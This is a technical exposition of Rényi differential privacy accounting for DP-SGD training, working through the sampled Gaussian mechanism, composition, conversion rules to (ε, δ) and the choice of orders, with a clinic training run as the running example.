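With ρ(10) = 0.1, an outcome of probability 0.5 can rise to at most 0.586, an increase of 17%. An outcome of probability one in a million can rise to 4.36 in a million. The relative protection weakens as outcomes get rarer, so anyone using this form of the guarantee has to estimate the baseline risk first.

### Gaussian noise without sampling

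Take P = N(1, σ²) and Q = N(0, σ²), the outputs with and without Ann's record. At an output z, the ratio P/Q is exp((2z − 1)/(2σ²)). To average its k-th power over Q, multiply by the density of Q, whose exponent is −z²/(2σ²), and complete the square:

−z² + 2kz − k = −(z − k)² + k(k − 1).

The part with (z − k)² is a Gaussian density centred at k, which integrates to 1. What remains is

E_Q[ (P/Q)^k ] = exp( k(k − 1) / (2σ²) ).

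Setting k = α, taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives the Rényi curve of Gaussian noise at sensitivity 1:

ρ(α) = α / (2σ²).

The formula is exact at every order for two answers that differ by 1. For σ = 1 it gives α/2, so the average loss is 0.5 for one step and would be 500 for 1,000 such steps. The example run can have a reasonable guarantee only because each step uses a random 1% of the records.

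### Reducing a training step to one dimension

A training step releases a noisy vector with one coordinate for every weight, and the vector depends on every record in the batch. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Mironov, Talwar and Zhang, 2019) reduces the computation of the step's Rényi curve to a comparison between two one-dimensional distributions. Lengths below are in units of the clipping norm, so a clipped gradient has length at most 1 and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ.

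Suppose for now that the other members of the batch are fixed, and let s be the sum of their clipped gradients. If Ann's record is not in the dataset, the output is s plus Gaussian noise. If her record is in the dataset, the output is s plus the same kind of noise with probability 1 − q, and s + g plus that noise with probability q, where g is her clipped gradient. Under Poisson sampling, adding Ann's record does not change the probability of drawing any particular set of other records.

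The outputs with and without her record are therefore two mixtures over all possible batches, with the same weights. Rényi divergence is *quasi-convex*, which means the divergence between two such mixtures is no greater than the largest divergence between their matching parts. So it is enough to consider the worst batch, as if the attacker knew everyone else in it.

Subtracting s from both outputs changes nothing. Gaussian noise looks the same in every direction, so the space can be rotated until g lies along the first axis. All the other coordinates then hold identical noise in both cases and contribute nothing to the divergence. If g is shorter than 1, the comparison is equivalent to one with a gradient of length 1 and more noise. Extra noise is a form of post-processing and cannot raise the divergence, so the worst case is a gradient of length exactly 1:

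- without the record: N(0, σ²)
- with the record: (1 − q) · N(0, σ²) + q · N(1, σ²)

This pair of distributions does not depend on the size of the network. The reduction is also tight for a single step, because a dataset in which every other gradient is zero and Ann's has the full length that clipping allows produces exactly this pair.

The privacy loss at an output z is now ln(1 − q + q · exp((2z − 1)/(2σ²))). For the example run, this loss compares with the unsampled loss as follows.

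| Output z | Chance of an output this high without the record | Loss without sampling | Loss with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.5 | −0.004 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.5 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 | 0.637 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 9.5 | 4.90 |

For ordinary outputs, sampling shrinks the loss roughly a hundredfold. The attacker learns little about Ann from an output near 1, because her record was probably not in the batch and noise alone could easily have produced that output. Noise alone is so unlikely to produce an output of 10 that the attacker concludes her record probably was in the batch. For an output that extreme, sampling subtracts only ln(1/q), about 4.6, from the loss.

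### Which direction is worse

The Rényi curve has to cover the pair of distributions in both directions. The loss can grow without limit when the mixture is in the numerator, as in the table, but it can never exceed ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, when the plain Gaussian is in the numerator, because the mixture's density is always at least 99% of the plain Gaussian's. The first direction clearly gives the larger divergence at high orders. At low orders the two divergences are close, and it takes a proof to show that the first is never smaller.

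Mironov and colleagues prove this for any noise distribution that is symmetric about its centre. They pair each output z with its mirror image 1 − z and show that the pair's combined contribution is at least as large with the mixture in the numerator, so an accountant needs to compute only that direction. This shortcut is safe for Rényi curves, which add up order by order, but not for (ε, δ) guarantees in general. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (2024) gives a simple sampled mechanism for which one direction is worse at every ε after one use, but not after two. The paper conjectures that Gaussian noise does not have this problem.

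### The sum for whole-number orders

Write R for the ratio of the density of N(1, σ²) to that of N(0, σ²). The quantity to compute is

A = E[ (1 − q + qR)^α ],

averaged over outputs without the record. For a whole number α, the binomial theorem expands the bracket into powers of R, and the calculation for unsampled Gaussian noise has already supplied the average of each power. So

A = Σₖ C(α, k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · exp( k(k − 1) / (2σ²) ), for k from 0 to α,

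ρ(α) = ln A / (α − 1).

Here C(α, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from α. In each term, the product of the factors before the exponential is the probability of getting k heads in α tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q, so these products add up to 1 over all k. The exponential equals 1 for k = 0 and k = 1, so only the terms with k ≥ 2 raise A above 1.

At α = 2 the three terms are 0.9801, 0.0198 and 0.0001 × e = 0.000272. Their sum is 1.000172, and its logarithm is 1.72 × 10⁻⁴. The table lists this value and those for some higher orders. Its middle columns show how much the k = 2 and k = α terms add to A beyond their coin-toss probabilities.

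| α | A − 1 | From k = 2 | From k = α | ρ(α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000172 | 0.000172 | (same term) | 1.72 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8 | 0.00628 | 0.00453 | 0.000145 | 8.94 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 9 | 0.0144 | 0.00577 | 0.00431 | 1.78 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 0.411 | 0.00713 | 0.349 | 3.83 × 10⁻² |
| 11 | 81.0 | 0.00863 | 76.9 | 0.441 |

The last term causes the jump. It equals q^α · exp(α(α − 1)/2), and increasing α by 1 multiplies it by q · e^α, which is a factor of 30 from α = 8 to 9 and 81 from 9 to 10. The last term makes up about 2% of A − 1 at α = 8, about 30% at α = 9, and about 85% at α = 10. In general, the last term passes 1 at α = 1 + 2σ² ln(1/q), which is about 10.2 for the example run.

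The term for k comes from a bell curve centred at z = k. At α = 10, the result therefore depends mostly on outputs near 10, which noise alone would produce about once in 10²³ steps, so no actual run will produce one. The tenth moment still includes them, and they matter because their tiny probability is multiplied by the tenth power of the likelihood ratio, which is enormous at those outputs.

No cleverer analysis could remove the jump. Dropping 1 − q from the bracket can only make A smaller, and Steinke uses this to obtain a lower limit, which for Gaussian noise is

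ρ(α) ≥ α/(2σ²) − (α/(α − 1)) · ln(1/q).

At α = 20 this gives 5.15 for the example run, which matches the exact value to two decimals. The value without sampling is 10. Sampling therefore divides the value by 5,800 at order 2 but by less than 2 at order 20. The conversion from the curve to ε can use whichever order gives the smallest ε, so large values at high orders don't raise the final ε if a lower order gives a smaller one.

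### Orders between whole numbers

The best order may be fractional, and then the binomial expansion has infinitely many terms. It also converges only where qR is smaller than 1 − q. Mironov and colleagues therefore split the range of outputs at

z₁ = 1/2 + σ² ln(1/q − 1),

the point where the two quantities are equal. In the example run it is about 5.1. Below z₁ they expand in powers of R, and above it they swap the roles of the two parts and use the powers α − k. Each integral now covers only half of the line, so its value is the familiar exponential multiplied by the chance that a Gaussian centred at the relevant power falls on the correct side of z₁. The program adds terms until the sum stops changing.

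Cruder methods use only the whole-number values. Since ρ never falls as α rises, ρ(9) is an upper bound on ρ(8.5). *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant* (Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan, 2020) gives a tighter bound. Because (α − 1)ρ(α) is convex, a straight line between its values at neighbouring whole numbers lies on or above it. For the example run, this bounds ρ(8.5) by 1.37 × 10⁻³, while rounding up to 9 gives 1.78 × 10⁻³.

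### Why the cost falls with the square of q

One might expect a record that enters 1% of batches to lose 1% as much privacy per step. At low orders it loses far less. Rewrite the bracket in A as 1 + q(R − 1). The average of R over outputs without the record is exactly 1, so the term proportional to q averages out to zero. The first term to survive is proportional to q², and keeping only that term gives

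ρ(α) ≈ q²α(e^(1/σ²) − 1)/2.

For large σ, this is close to q²α/(2σ²), which is the unsampled curve multiplied by q². At σ = 1, it is about 1.7 times as large as that approximation because of the factor e − 1.

Halving q to 0.005 in the example run lowers ρ(2) to 4.30 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of its earlier value. ρ(8) falls by a factor of 4.7, because the terms with higher powers of q shrink faster. ρ(10) falls by a factor of 129, to 2.97 × 10⁻⁴, because the jump in the curve has moved up to an order of about 11.6. A pass through the data now takes twice as many steps, but ρ(2) for each step is a quarter as large, so the total at α = 2 for the whole pass is halved.

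This effect is called *privacy amplification by sampling*. Its drawback is that smaller batches with the same σ have more noise relative to the signal. A fair comparison is with a step that uses all 50,000 records and has the same noise in the average gradient as the example run. The noise on its sum must be 100 times as large, so its noise multiplier is 100 and its curve is α/20,000. At α = 2, that gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.72 × 10⁻⁴ for the sampled step. The full-batch step has somewhat better privacy but needs about 100 times as many gradients, so sampling mainly saves computation.

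An older amplification rule applies directly to (ε, δ) guarantees. Running an (ε, δ) mechanism on a random sample gives ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ, so for small ε the loss shrinks only in proportion to q. Steinke explains that applying this rule at every step and then adding up the steps overstates the privacy loss, because the analysis has to bound the tail of the loss once for the noise and again for the total. With the Rényi curve, the tail is bounded only once, at the end. All forms of amplification require the membership of each batch to stay secret. If someone can learn from a log file which steps used Ann's record, the privacy loss for those steps is the same as it would be without sampling.

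### A closed form and its conditions

Mironov and colleagues also prove a formula that needs no sum:

ρ(α) ≤ 2q²α/σ².

It holds when q ≤ 1/5, σ ≥ 4, and α satisfies two upper limits. With L = ln(1 + 1/(q(α − 1))), they are

α ≤ σ²L/2 − 2 ln σ,

α ≤ (σ²L²/2 − ln 5 − 2 ln σ) / (L + ln(qα) + 1/(2σ²)).

The proof divides the outputs into ordinary and very high ones. A quadratic bound covers the ordinary outputs, and the limits on α keep the contribution of the very high ones small. For q = 0.01 and σ = 4, the formula is valid for orders up to about 14. At order α = 8 it gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, nearly four times the exact value of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

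The formula does not apply to the example run, which has σ = 1. Using it anyway is risky because the error is not obvious at first. At α = 8 it would give 1.6 × 10⁻³, above the exact 8.94 × 10⁻⁴, and at α = 9 it would still be slightly too high. At α = 10, however, it would give 0.002, well below the exact 0.038. Software should compute the sum or the series, and the closed form is more useful for understanding how the Rényi divergence depends on q, σ and α.

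### Sampling with other mechanisms

The same sum works for any mechanism under Poisson sampling and add-or-remove neighbours. Steinke proves that if the unsampled mechanism has the Rényi curve ρ(k), we can replace exp(k(k − 1)/(2σ²)) with exp((k − 1)ρ(k)) in each term with k ≥ 2.

Wang and colleagues had earlier found the first general bound, for batches of a fixed size and replace-one neighbours. If q is the fraction of records in the batch and ρ is the unsampled curve, the sampled curve ρ′ satisfies, for whole-number α ≥ 2,

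ρ′(α) ≤ 1/(α − 1) · ln( 1 + q² · C(α, 2) · m₂ + Σⱼ q^j · C(α, j) · e^((j−1)ρ(j)) · mⱼ ), for j from 3 to α,

where

m₂ = min{ 4(e^ρ(2) − 1), e^ρ(2) · min{2, (e^ρ(∞) − 1)²} },

mⱼ = min{ 2, (e^ρ(∞) − 1)^j }.

Again there is no term proportional to q. The extra constants 2 and 4 arise because, when a record is replaced, both datasets contain a version of it that may contribute, so neither output has the plain distribution that made the earlier calculation easy. For Gaussian noise, ρ(∞) is infinite and mⱼ is 2. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) later gave a sharper bound for this case.

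The terms with ρ(∞) help mechanisms whose loss has a maximum. For example, with Laplace noise, a worst-case loss of 1 and a 1% sample, the older amplification rule caps the sampled loss at ln(1 + 0.01(e − 1)), or about 0.017. The Rényi curve levels off at that value and has no late jump like the Gaussian's.

A much simpler rule appears in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), a project that checks the theory with a computer proof assistant:

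ρ′(α) ≤ 1/(α − 1) · ln( 1 − q + q · e^((α−1)ρ(α)) ).

It is easier to prove but loses the cancellation that produced q². For the example run at α = 2, it gives 0.017, about 99 times the exact value.

### Zero-concentrated differential privacy

The unsampled Gaussian curve is a straight line through the origin, and one number, its slope, describes it completely. The linear bound in Bun and Steinke's version of concentrated differential privacy, called *zero-concentrated differential privacy*, has the same shape. For some constant c,

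ρ(α) ≤ cα for every α > 1.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at sensitivity 1 meets this definition with c = 1/(2σ²), and the bound is exact at all orders. A mechanism with pure ε-differential privacy meets it with c = ε²/2. The tail of the privacy loss is no heavier than that of a Gaussian with mean c and variance 2c. For a group of k records, the slope c becomes k²c.

The definition suits statistical releases that add Gaussian noise to answers computed from all the records, such as the 2020 census tables, but it suits DP-SGD badly. At high orders the sampled curve approaches α/(2σ²) minus a constant, so a line from the origin that stays above it everywhere needs a slope of at least 1/(2σ²), the same as without sampling. For the example run that is c = 0.5, as if every step used every record. The sampled Gaussian fails the definition only for slopes below 1/(2σ²), although Mironov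 and colleagues state that it does not satisfy the definition at all.

Bun, Dwork, Rothblum and Steinke proposed a remedy in 2018, which requires the straight-line bound to hold only up to a maximum order. If the line covers the whole-number orders up to 9, the example run needs a slope of about 0.0002, about 2,500 times smaller. But this requires choosing the maximum order in advance, and the line still overstates the Rényi divergence at most orders below it. At α = 2, the line gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, more than twice the exact value. A Rényi accountant avoids both problems by storing the computed value at each order.

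## Adding up the steps and converting to (ε, δ)

After computing the Rényi curve of one training step, the accountant adds up the steps and converts the totals into an ε. The addition loosens the bound very little, but the conversion loosens it more, by an amount that depends on the formula. For the example run, the same totals give ε = 2.54 under a rule from 2017 and ε = 2.11 under a rule from 2019.

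### Why bounds of the same order add

Consider two steps of a run. The first produces an output x, with density P₁(x) on dataset D and Q₁(x) on its neighbour D′. The second produces an output y, with densities P₂(y|x) and Q₂(y|x) that may depend on x in any way. The density of the two outputs together is a product, so the moment behind their joint Rényi divergence is

∫∫ (P₁P₂)^α (Q₁Q₂)^(1−α) dy dx = ∫ P₁^α Q₁^(1−α) · [ ∫ P₂^α Q₂^(1−α) dy ] dx.

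If the second step has the Rényi curve ρ₂(α) for every possible x, the bracket is at most e^((α−1)ρ₂(α)), and this constant can move outside the integral. The integral that remains is at most e^((α−1)ρ₁(α)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives

D_α ≤ ρ₁(α) + ρ₂(α).

Mironov proves the rule this way, and repeating the argument covers any number of steps.

The words "for every possible x" matter because the gradients at one step depend on the weights that earlier steps produced. DP-SGD meets the condition because a step's clipping and noise give it the same curve whatever the current weights are. The steps may also have different settings. If an engineer plans to use more noise in the second half of training, the total is the sum of two curves, each multiplied by its number of steps. But the proof assumes that ρ₂(α) is fixed in advance, so the total needs a further argument if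 the engineer picks the later noise levels after looking at the half-trained model.

Adding (ε, δ) pairs is also valid, but it gave ε ≈ 840 for the example run. The strong composition theorem, also called advanced composition, does even worse here. In the form that Mironov quotes, T uses of an (ε₀, δ₀) mechanism satisfy

ε = √(2T ln(1/δ′)) · ε₀ + Tε₀(e^ε₀ − 1), with total δ = Tδ₀ + δ′.

Splitting δ = 10⁻⁵ equally between the two parts leaves δ₀ = 5 × 10⁻⁹ for each step, and at that δ₀ one step of the example run has ε₀ ≈ 0.92. The formula then gives a total ε of about 1,550. Its second term alone exceeds Tε₀ whenever ε₀ is above ln 2 (about 0.69). Only the rarest outputs of a step have a privacy loss as large as 0.92, while typical outputs have a loss of around 0.01. A single (ε₀, δ₀) pair cannot represent both the size of the large losses and how rare they are, so the theorem has to assume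 that they are common.

### The accountant as an algorithm

The whole procedure takes five steps.

1. Choose a list of orders, such as the whole numbers from 2 to 64.
2. At each order, compute ρ(α) for one training step from q and σ.
3. Multiply by T, or add up the curves if the steps differ.
4. At each order, convert the total into an ε at the chosen δ.
5. Report the smallest ε on the list, or 0 if the smallest is negative.

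Step 5 is valid because each order gives a true guarantee for the same run, so the strongest one also holds. Choosing it leaks nothing about the records because the calculation doesn't use them.

The best order α balances two terms in ε. Tρ(α) grows with α, while the penalty added by the conversion shrinks. The penalty is large at low orders because only a low moment of the privacy loss has been bounded.

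### Mironov's conversion rule

Write r for the total Tρ(α) at one order. Mironov's rule states that the run is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues used the same bound in different notation.

Let S be any set of trained models, and let P(S) and Q(S) be the probabilities that training on D and D′, respectively, produces a model in S. The proof first derives the limit on P(S) stated in the previous section, then checks two cases.

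Start by splitting the density P into two factors, P/Q^((α−1)/α) and Q^((α−1)/α), and integrate their product over S. Hölder's inequality, a generalization of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, bounds the result:

P(S) ≤ ( ∫ P^α Q^(1−α) )^(1/α) · Q(S)^((α−1)/α).

The integral is at most e^((α−1)r), so

P(S) ≤ ( e^r · Q(S) )^(1−1/α).

Call the quantity in brackets X. If X^(1−1/α) is at most δ, then P(S) ≤ δ and the definition holds for this set with nothing more to prove. Otherwise X is greater than δ^(α/(α−1)), which means that X^(−1/α) is less than δ^(−1/(α−1)). Then

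P(S) ≤ X · X^(−1/α) ≤ e^r · Q(S) · δ^(−1/(α−1)) = e^ε · Q(S),

with ε as in the rule. Every set therefore satisfies at least one of P(S) ≤ δ and P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S), and either is enough for P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S) + δ.

### The tangent rule

The proof shows that P(S) is at most the *larger* of e^ε · Q(S) and δ, which is stronger than necessary because the definition allows their *sum*. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy* (Balle, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) uses this slack to give a tighter conversion.

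Each set S can be plotted as a point with x = Q(S) and y = P(S). By Hölder's inequality, every point lies on or below the curve y = (e^r x)^(1−1/α), which rises steeply from zero and then flattens. An (ε, δ) guarantee requires every point to lie on or below the line y = e^ε x + δ, so the conversion is valid if the line never falls below the curve. Mironov's line is steeper than necessary. Where the curve reaches height δ, the line is already at 2δ, and the two never meet. The flattest valid line that starts at height δ is tangent to the curve.

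Finding this tangent takes a few lines of algebra. At a point t, the curve has height f(t) and slope (1 − 1/α) · f(t)/t, so its tangent meets the vertical axis at f(t)/α. Setting this equal to δ gives f(t) = αδ, and therefore t = e^(−r) · (αδ)^(α/(α−1)). The slope at this point is (α − 1)δ/t, and its logarithm is

ε = r + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(δα)/(α − 1).

*The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, 2020) derives the same formula in a different way, which also shows why it is tighter than Mironov's rule. The definition is hardest to satisfy on the set S of all outputs whose privacy loss Z is greater than ε. On that set, P(S) − e^ε · Q(S) equals the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)) over runs with the record, so δ must be at least this average. An output with a loss just above ε adds almost nothing to the average. A cruder calculation counts the full probability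 of every output with Z > ε, and bounding that probability by the moment of e^Z gives exactly Mironov's rule.

Canonne and colleagues instead look for the smallest constant c for which

max(0, 1 − e^(ε−z)) ≤ c · e^((α−1)z) at every z.

Averaging both sides gives δ = c · e^((α−1)r). The two sides are equal at z = ε − ln(1 − 1/α), where an output counts for only 1/α of its probability. At α = 8, this makes δ about 20 times smaller than under Mironov's rule at the same ε.

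Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)*, gives computer-checked proofs of both rules and describes the tangent rule as standard. The formula can give a negative ε when the total is tiny and δ is large, and then ε = 0 is a valid guarantee.

### The example run

With δ = 10⁻⁵, ln(1/δ) is 11.513. At α = 8 the total is 1,000 × 8.94 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.894, and Mironov's rule gives

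ε = 0.894 + 11.513/7 = 2.54.

The tangent rule adds ln(7/8) = −0.134 and subtracts ln(8)/7 = 0.297, which leaves 2.11. The neighbouring orders do worse under both rules.

| α | Tρ(α) | ε, Mironov's rule | ε, tangent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.469 | 3.35 | 2.72 |
| 6 | 0.583 | 2.89 | 2.35 |
| 7 | 0.714 | 2.63 | 2.15 |
| 8 | 0.894 | 2.54 | 2.11 |
| 9 | 1.782 | 3.22 | 2.83 |

Using the tangent rule instead of Mironov's lowers ε by 0.43 without changing the algorithm, the noise or the trained model. An engineer could instead use the difference to train for longer. Under the tangent rule, the run could last 1,538 steps before ε reached 2.54, the value Mironov's rule gives for 1,000 steps.

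The same totals give an ε for any other δ. At α = 8, making δ ten times smaller adds ln(10)/7, or about 0.33, to ε. The run therefore also satisfies ε = 2.44 at δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 3.09 at δ = 10⁻⁸. A stricter δ increases ε fairly little, which is a good reason not to settle for one close to 1/n.

The number of steps has an uneven effect. Ten times as many steps, 10,000, give ε = 6.72 at α = 4, about 3.2 times the original value. This is close to the square root of ten, and a simple case explains why. If the total were a straight line cα, Mironov's rule would be at its best at α = 1 + √(ln(1/δ)/c) and would give

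ε = c + 2√(c ln(1/δ)).

Since c is proportional to T, ε grows roughly with √T as long as c is small.

Taking ten times *fewer* steps, however, lowers ε only to 1.22, at α = 9. A shorter run would benefit from a higher order, but the sampled Gaussian's curve jumps between 9 and 10, so higher orders don't help. The jump also raises ε for the original run. At low orders, that run's curve is close to a line with c = 0.086. If it stayed on that line at higher orders, the best order would be about 12.6 and Mironov's rule would give ε = 2.07 rather than 2.54.

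Adding curves before converting also helps when training is only one of several releases. Suppose the clinic also publishes its number of patients, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 20. This release has the curve α/800, which adds 0.01 at order 8, so the model and the count together have ε = 2.12 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Converting the count separately gives ε = 0.18 at the same δ, and adding the two pairs gives ε = 2.29 at δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is worse in both ε and δ.

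Published and software-computed values of ε may come from either rule. Bok notes that the libraries Opacus and JAX-Privacy both offer Rényi accountants. To check which rule an installed version of these libraries or Google's dp-accounting uses, someone can repeat the example run. With q = 0.01, σ = 1, 1,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, an ε near 2.5 suggests Mironov's rule, and one near 2.1 suggests the tangent rule.

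### Choosing the orders

A poor list of orders never makes the guarantee false, but it can make ε much larger than necessary. For the clinic's patient count, the best order is about 77, where the tangent rule gives ε = 0.178. If the list stops at 32, ε rises to 0.268, about 50% more. The penalty term alone is 0.23 at order 32, so this list would give an ε of at least 0.23 even for a program that never read the data.

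A list of α values that starts too high can overstate ε when privacy is very weak. If every one of 1,000 steps used all the records with σ = 1, the total Rényi bound would be 500α. A list starting at 2 would give ε ≈ 1,010, while α = 1.15 gives about 650. Neither guarantee offers meaningful protection, but the difference could mislead someone comparing two weak settings.

The warning sign in both cases is a best order at the end of the list. Bok proves why this sign is reliable. Multiplying the tangent rule by α − 1 gives

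(α − 1) · ε(α) = T(α − 1)ρ(α) + (α − 1)ln(α − 1) − α ln α − ln δ.

The first term on the right is convex in α, so its graph never bends downwards. The remaining terms have second derivative 1/(α(α − 1)), which is positive, so the right-hand side is strictly convex. It stays convex after subtracting c(α − 1) for any constant c, so the orders with ε(α) ≤ c form a single interval. If ε had two separate low points, a level c above both of them but below the peak between them would split this interval in two, so ε can have only one.

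Bok's accountant assumes fixed-size batches and replace-one neighbours, but this part of the proof needs only the convexity of (α − 1)ρ(α), which the Poisson-sampled curve also has. If ε is still falling at the end of the list, a better order lies beyond it. If ε falls and then rises within the list, there is no better order elsewhere. For the example run, the values at 7, 8 and 9 place the minimum between 7 and 9. The property also lets a binary search find the best whole-number order up to some maximum, and the number of orders it checks grows only with the logarithm of that maximum.

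The spacing of the list usually matters less than its range. Mironov composed up to 100 rounds of three simple mechanisms and found that the best of 13 fixed orders, which ran from 1.5 to 64 and also included infinity, gave nearly the same bounds as the best possible order. Those 13 orders include 8, so they give ε = 2.11 for the example run. But the choice of orders matters more for DP-SGD than for those simple mechanisms, because of the jump in its curve. Without 8, the nearest orders on the list would be 6, which gives ε = 2.35, and 16, which gives more than 3,000. A list with every whole number up to about 64, and some fractions at the low end, avoids this with little extra computation. Fractional orders improve the example run only slightly, from ε = 2.108 at α = 8 to 2.101 at α = 7.8.

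### The best conversion from one order

The tangent rule still discards something. Any set S divides the possible models into two groups, those in S and those outside it. Hölder's inequality uses only the first group, but the Rényi bound limits both together. With p for P(S) and x for Q(S), the full constraint is

p^α x^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α (1 − x)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)r).

Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Three Variants of Differential Privacy*, derive the best possible conversion from a Rényi guarantee at a single order. In these terms, the smallest valid δ is the largest value of p − e^ε · x under the constraint. They turn this into a convex optimization problem in one variable. They report that their bounds may allow about 100 more training steps than the moments accountant's conversion for the same privacy budget.

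The tangent rule already provides most of that gain. For the example run at α = 8, the right-hand side of the constraint is about 521, and the term the tangent rule ignores is about 1. Including that term lowers ε by roughly 0.0003. Canonne and colleagues implemented both methods and found very similar results in the range they cared about, but the exact optimum was numerically unstable for small δ. Bok also keeps the tangent rule because it has a simple formula and a single minimum.

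The ignored term matters when the total privacy loss is tiny. For one step of the example run at α = 8, the right-hand side is only 1.006, so a term close to 1 is nearly all of it. Asoodeh and colleagues have a second closed formula for this case, which Sato also verifies:

ε = 1/(α − 1) · ln( 1 + (e^((α−1)r) − 1)/(αδ) ).

This conversion applies when αδ is at most 1. For a single step, it gives ε = 0.63 at δ = 10⁻⁵, while the tangent rule's best is 0.96. It also gives exactly 0 when r is 0, which removes the false minimum of 0.23 for a program that never read the data. For the full 1,000 steps, it gives 2.24 at order 8, which is larger than the tangent rule's result. An accountant can compute both and keep the smaller ε.

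### The best conversion from the whole curve

The following toy mechanism shows that there is little room to improve the example run's ε, even with a formula that combines several orders instead of choosing one. The mechanism publishes a single bit, which is 1 with probability 8 × 10⁻⁵ if Ann's record is in the data and 8.51 × 10⁻⁶ if it is not. This is a lopsided form of *randomized response*, a survey technique in which people give their true yes-or-no answer with some probability and the opposite answer otherwise.

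At every whole-number order from 2 upwards, the mechanism's Rényi divergence is within the example run's total, and at order 8 it almost equals the total. A rule that sees only those totals cannot distinguish the mechanism from the training run, so its answer has to be true of both. But at δ = 10⁻⁵ the mechanism needs

ε = ln( (8 × 10⁻⁵ − 10⁻⁵) / (8.51 × 10⁻⁶) ) = 2.107.

No rule based on the whole-number orders can therefore report less than 2.107, and the tangent rule already reports 2.108.

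Riess and colleagues use the same kind of witness to prove a general theorem. They describe an attack by its rates of false positives and missed members. An attack reduces the trained model to a yes-or-no answer, which is post-processing, so the Rényi divergence of order α between the answers with and without the record cannot exceed ρ(α). Each order therefore allows some pairs of error rates and rules out others. Since the mechanism satisfies the bounds at all orders, every attack's error rates must lie in the region that all the bounds allow.

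The theorem states that no valid conversion rule can improve on this intersection. For any point on its boundary, there is a randomized response mechanism whose single output bit has exactly those error rates. Since the output is already a yes-or-no answer, reducing it to one loses nothing, and the mechanism's Rényi divergence at each order is exactly the quantity that the region limits. The mechanism therefore satisfies the entire curve, and a conversion rule that excluded the point would be wrong about it. Zhu, Dong and Wang had conjectured the result in 2022.

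For a single δ, the intersection barely improves on the tangent rule at the best order. It helps much more with limiting the error rates, because different orders set the limit at different error rates. The table compares the limits it gives for the example run, using whole-number orders from 2 upwards, with those that follow from ε = 2.11 and δ = 10⁻⁵ alone.

| False positive rate | Highest true positive rate, from (ε, δ) | Highest true positive rate, from the Rényi curve |
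|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.83% | 0.49% |
| 1% | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 41.2% | 13.0% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 69.9% |

Order 6 gives the strictest bound at a false positive rate of 1%, and order 5 does at 5%. The accountant has already computed ρ(α) at these orders, but reporting only the smallest ε discards those values.

The extra computation is small. Riess and colleagues use a grid of orders between 0.5 and 100, and evaluating 1,000 error rates takes a few milliseconds per order. Orders between 0.5 and 1 are outside the usual definition of Rényi differential privacy, but the divergence is still defined there, and leaving them out loosens the result even for plain Gaussian noise.

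The theorem covers conversion rules that use only a mechanism's Rényi bounds. When Riess and colleagues apply the optimal conversion to a single release with Gaussian noise and σ = 1, the limits on an attacker are still visibly looser than the exact ones for that noise. This is because the conversion must also hold for randomized response mechanisms, which satisfy the same bounds and are easier to attack. An accountant that uses the actual distribution of the Gaussian privacy loss doesn't have to allow for those mechanisms.

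## Comparing Rényi accountants with lossless ones

No conversion rule can bring the example run's ε much below 2.11, because the Rényi totals leave out some information about the privacy loss. A lossless accountant keeps the whole distribution of the loss and gives ε ≈ 1.83 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for the same run.

### The hockey-stick divergence

For two output distributions P and Q with privacy loss Z, the smallest δ that works at a given ε is the average that the tangent rule bounds with one moment of e^Z:

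δ(ε) = E_P[ max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)) ].

This quantity is the *hockey-stick divergence*. It is named for the shape of the graph of max(0, x − e^ε), which is flat and then rises in a straight line. A lossless accountant computes this average directly, at any ε.

The function δ(ε) and the distribution of the privacy loss contain the same information. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2024), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, show how to recover the distribution from δ(ε), with the density of the loss at a value s given by δ″(s) − δ′(s).

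For one release with Gaussian noise and sensitivity 1, the average has an exact formula. With Φ(x) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x,

δ(ε) = Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ).

At σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε = 4.38. The Rényi curve of the same release is exactly α/2, but converting it gives ε = 5.30 with Mironov's rule and ε = 4.73 with the tangent rule.

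Both rules give more than 4.38 because they must also hold for other mechanisms whose Rényi divergence is at most α/2. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (Zhu, Dong and Wang, 2021) gives the example of a randomized response that reports the true answer with probability 0.731. At δ = 0.3, its ε is 0.471, while the Gaussian release's is 0.277. Any valid rule that uses only the α/2 bound must therefore give at least 0.471 for both.

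### Dominating pairs

The formula for δ(ε) compares two particular distributions, but a guarantee has to cover all pairs of neighbouring datasets. A *dominating pair* is a pair of distributions (P, Q) whose hockey-stick divergence is at least as large as that between the mechanism's outputs on any two neighbouring datasets, at every threshold x = e^ε from zero upwards. Thresholds below 1 correspond to negative values of ε, which are not normally reported but are needed in the proof for several steps.

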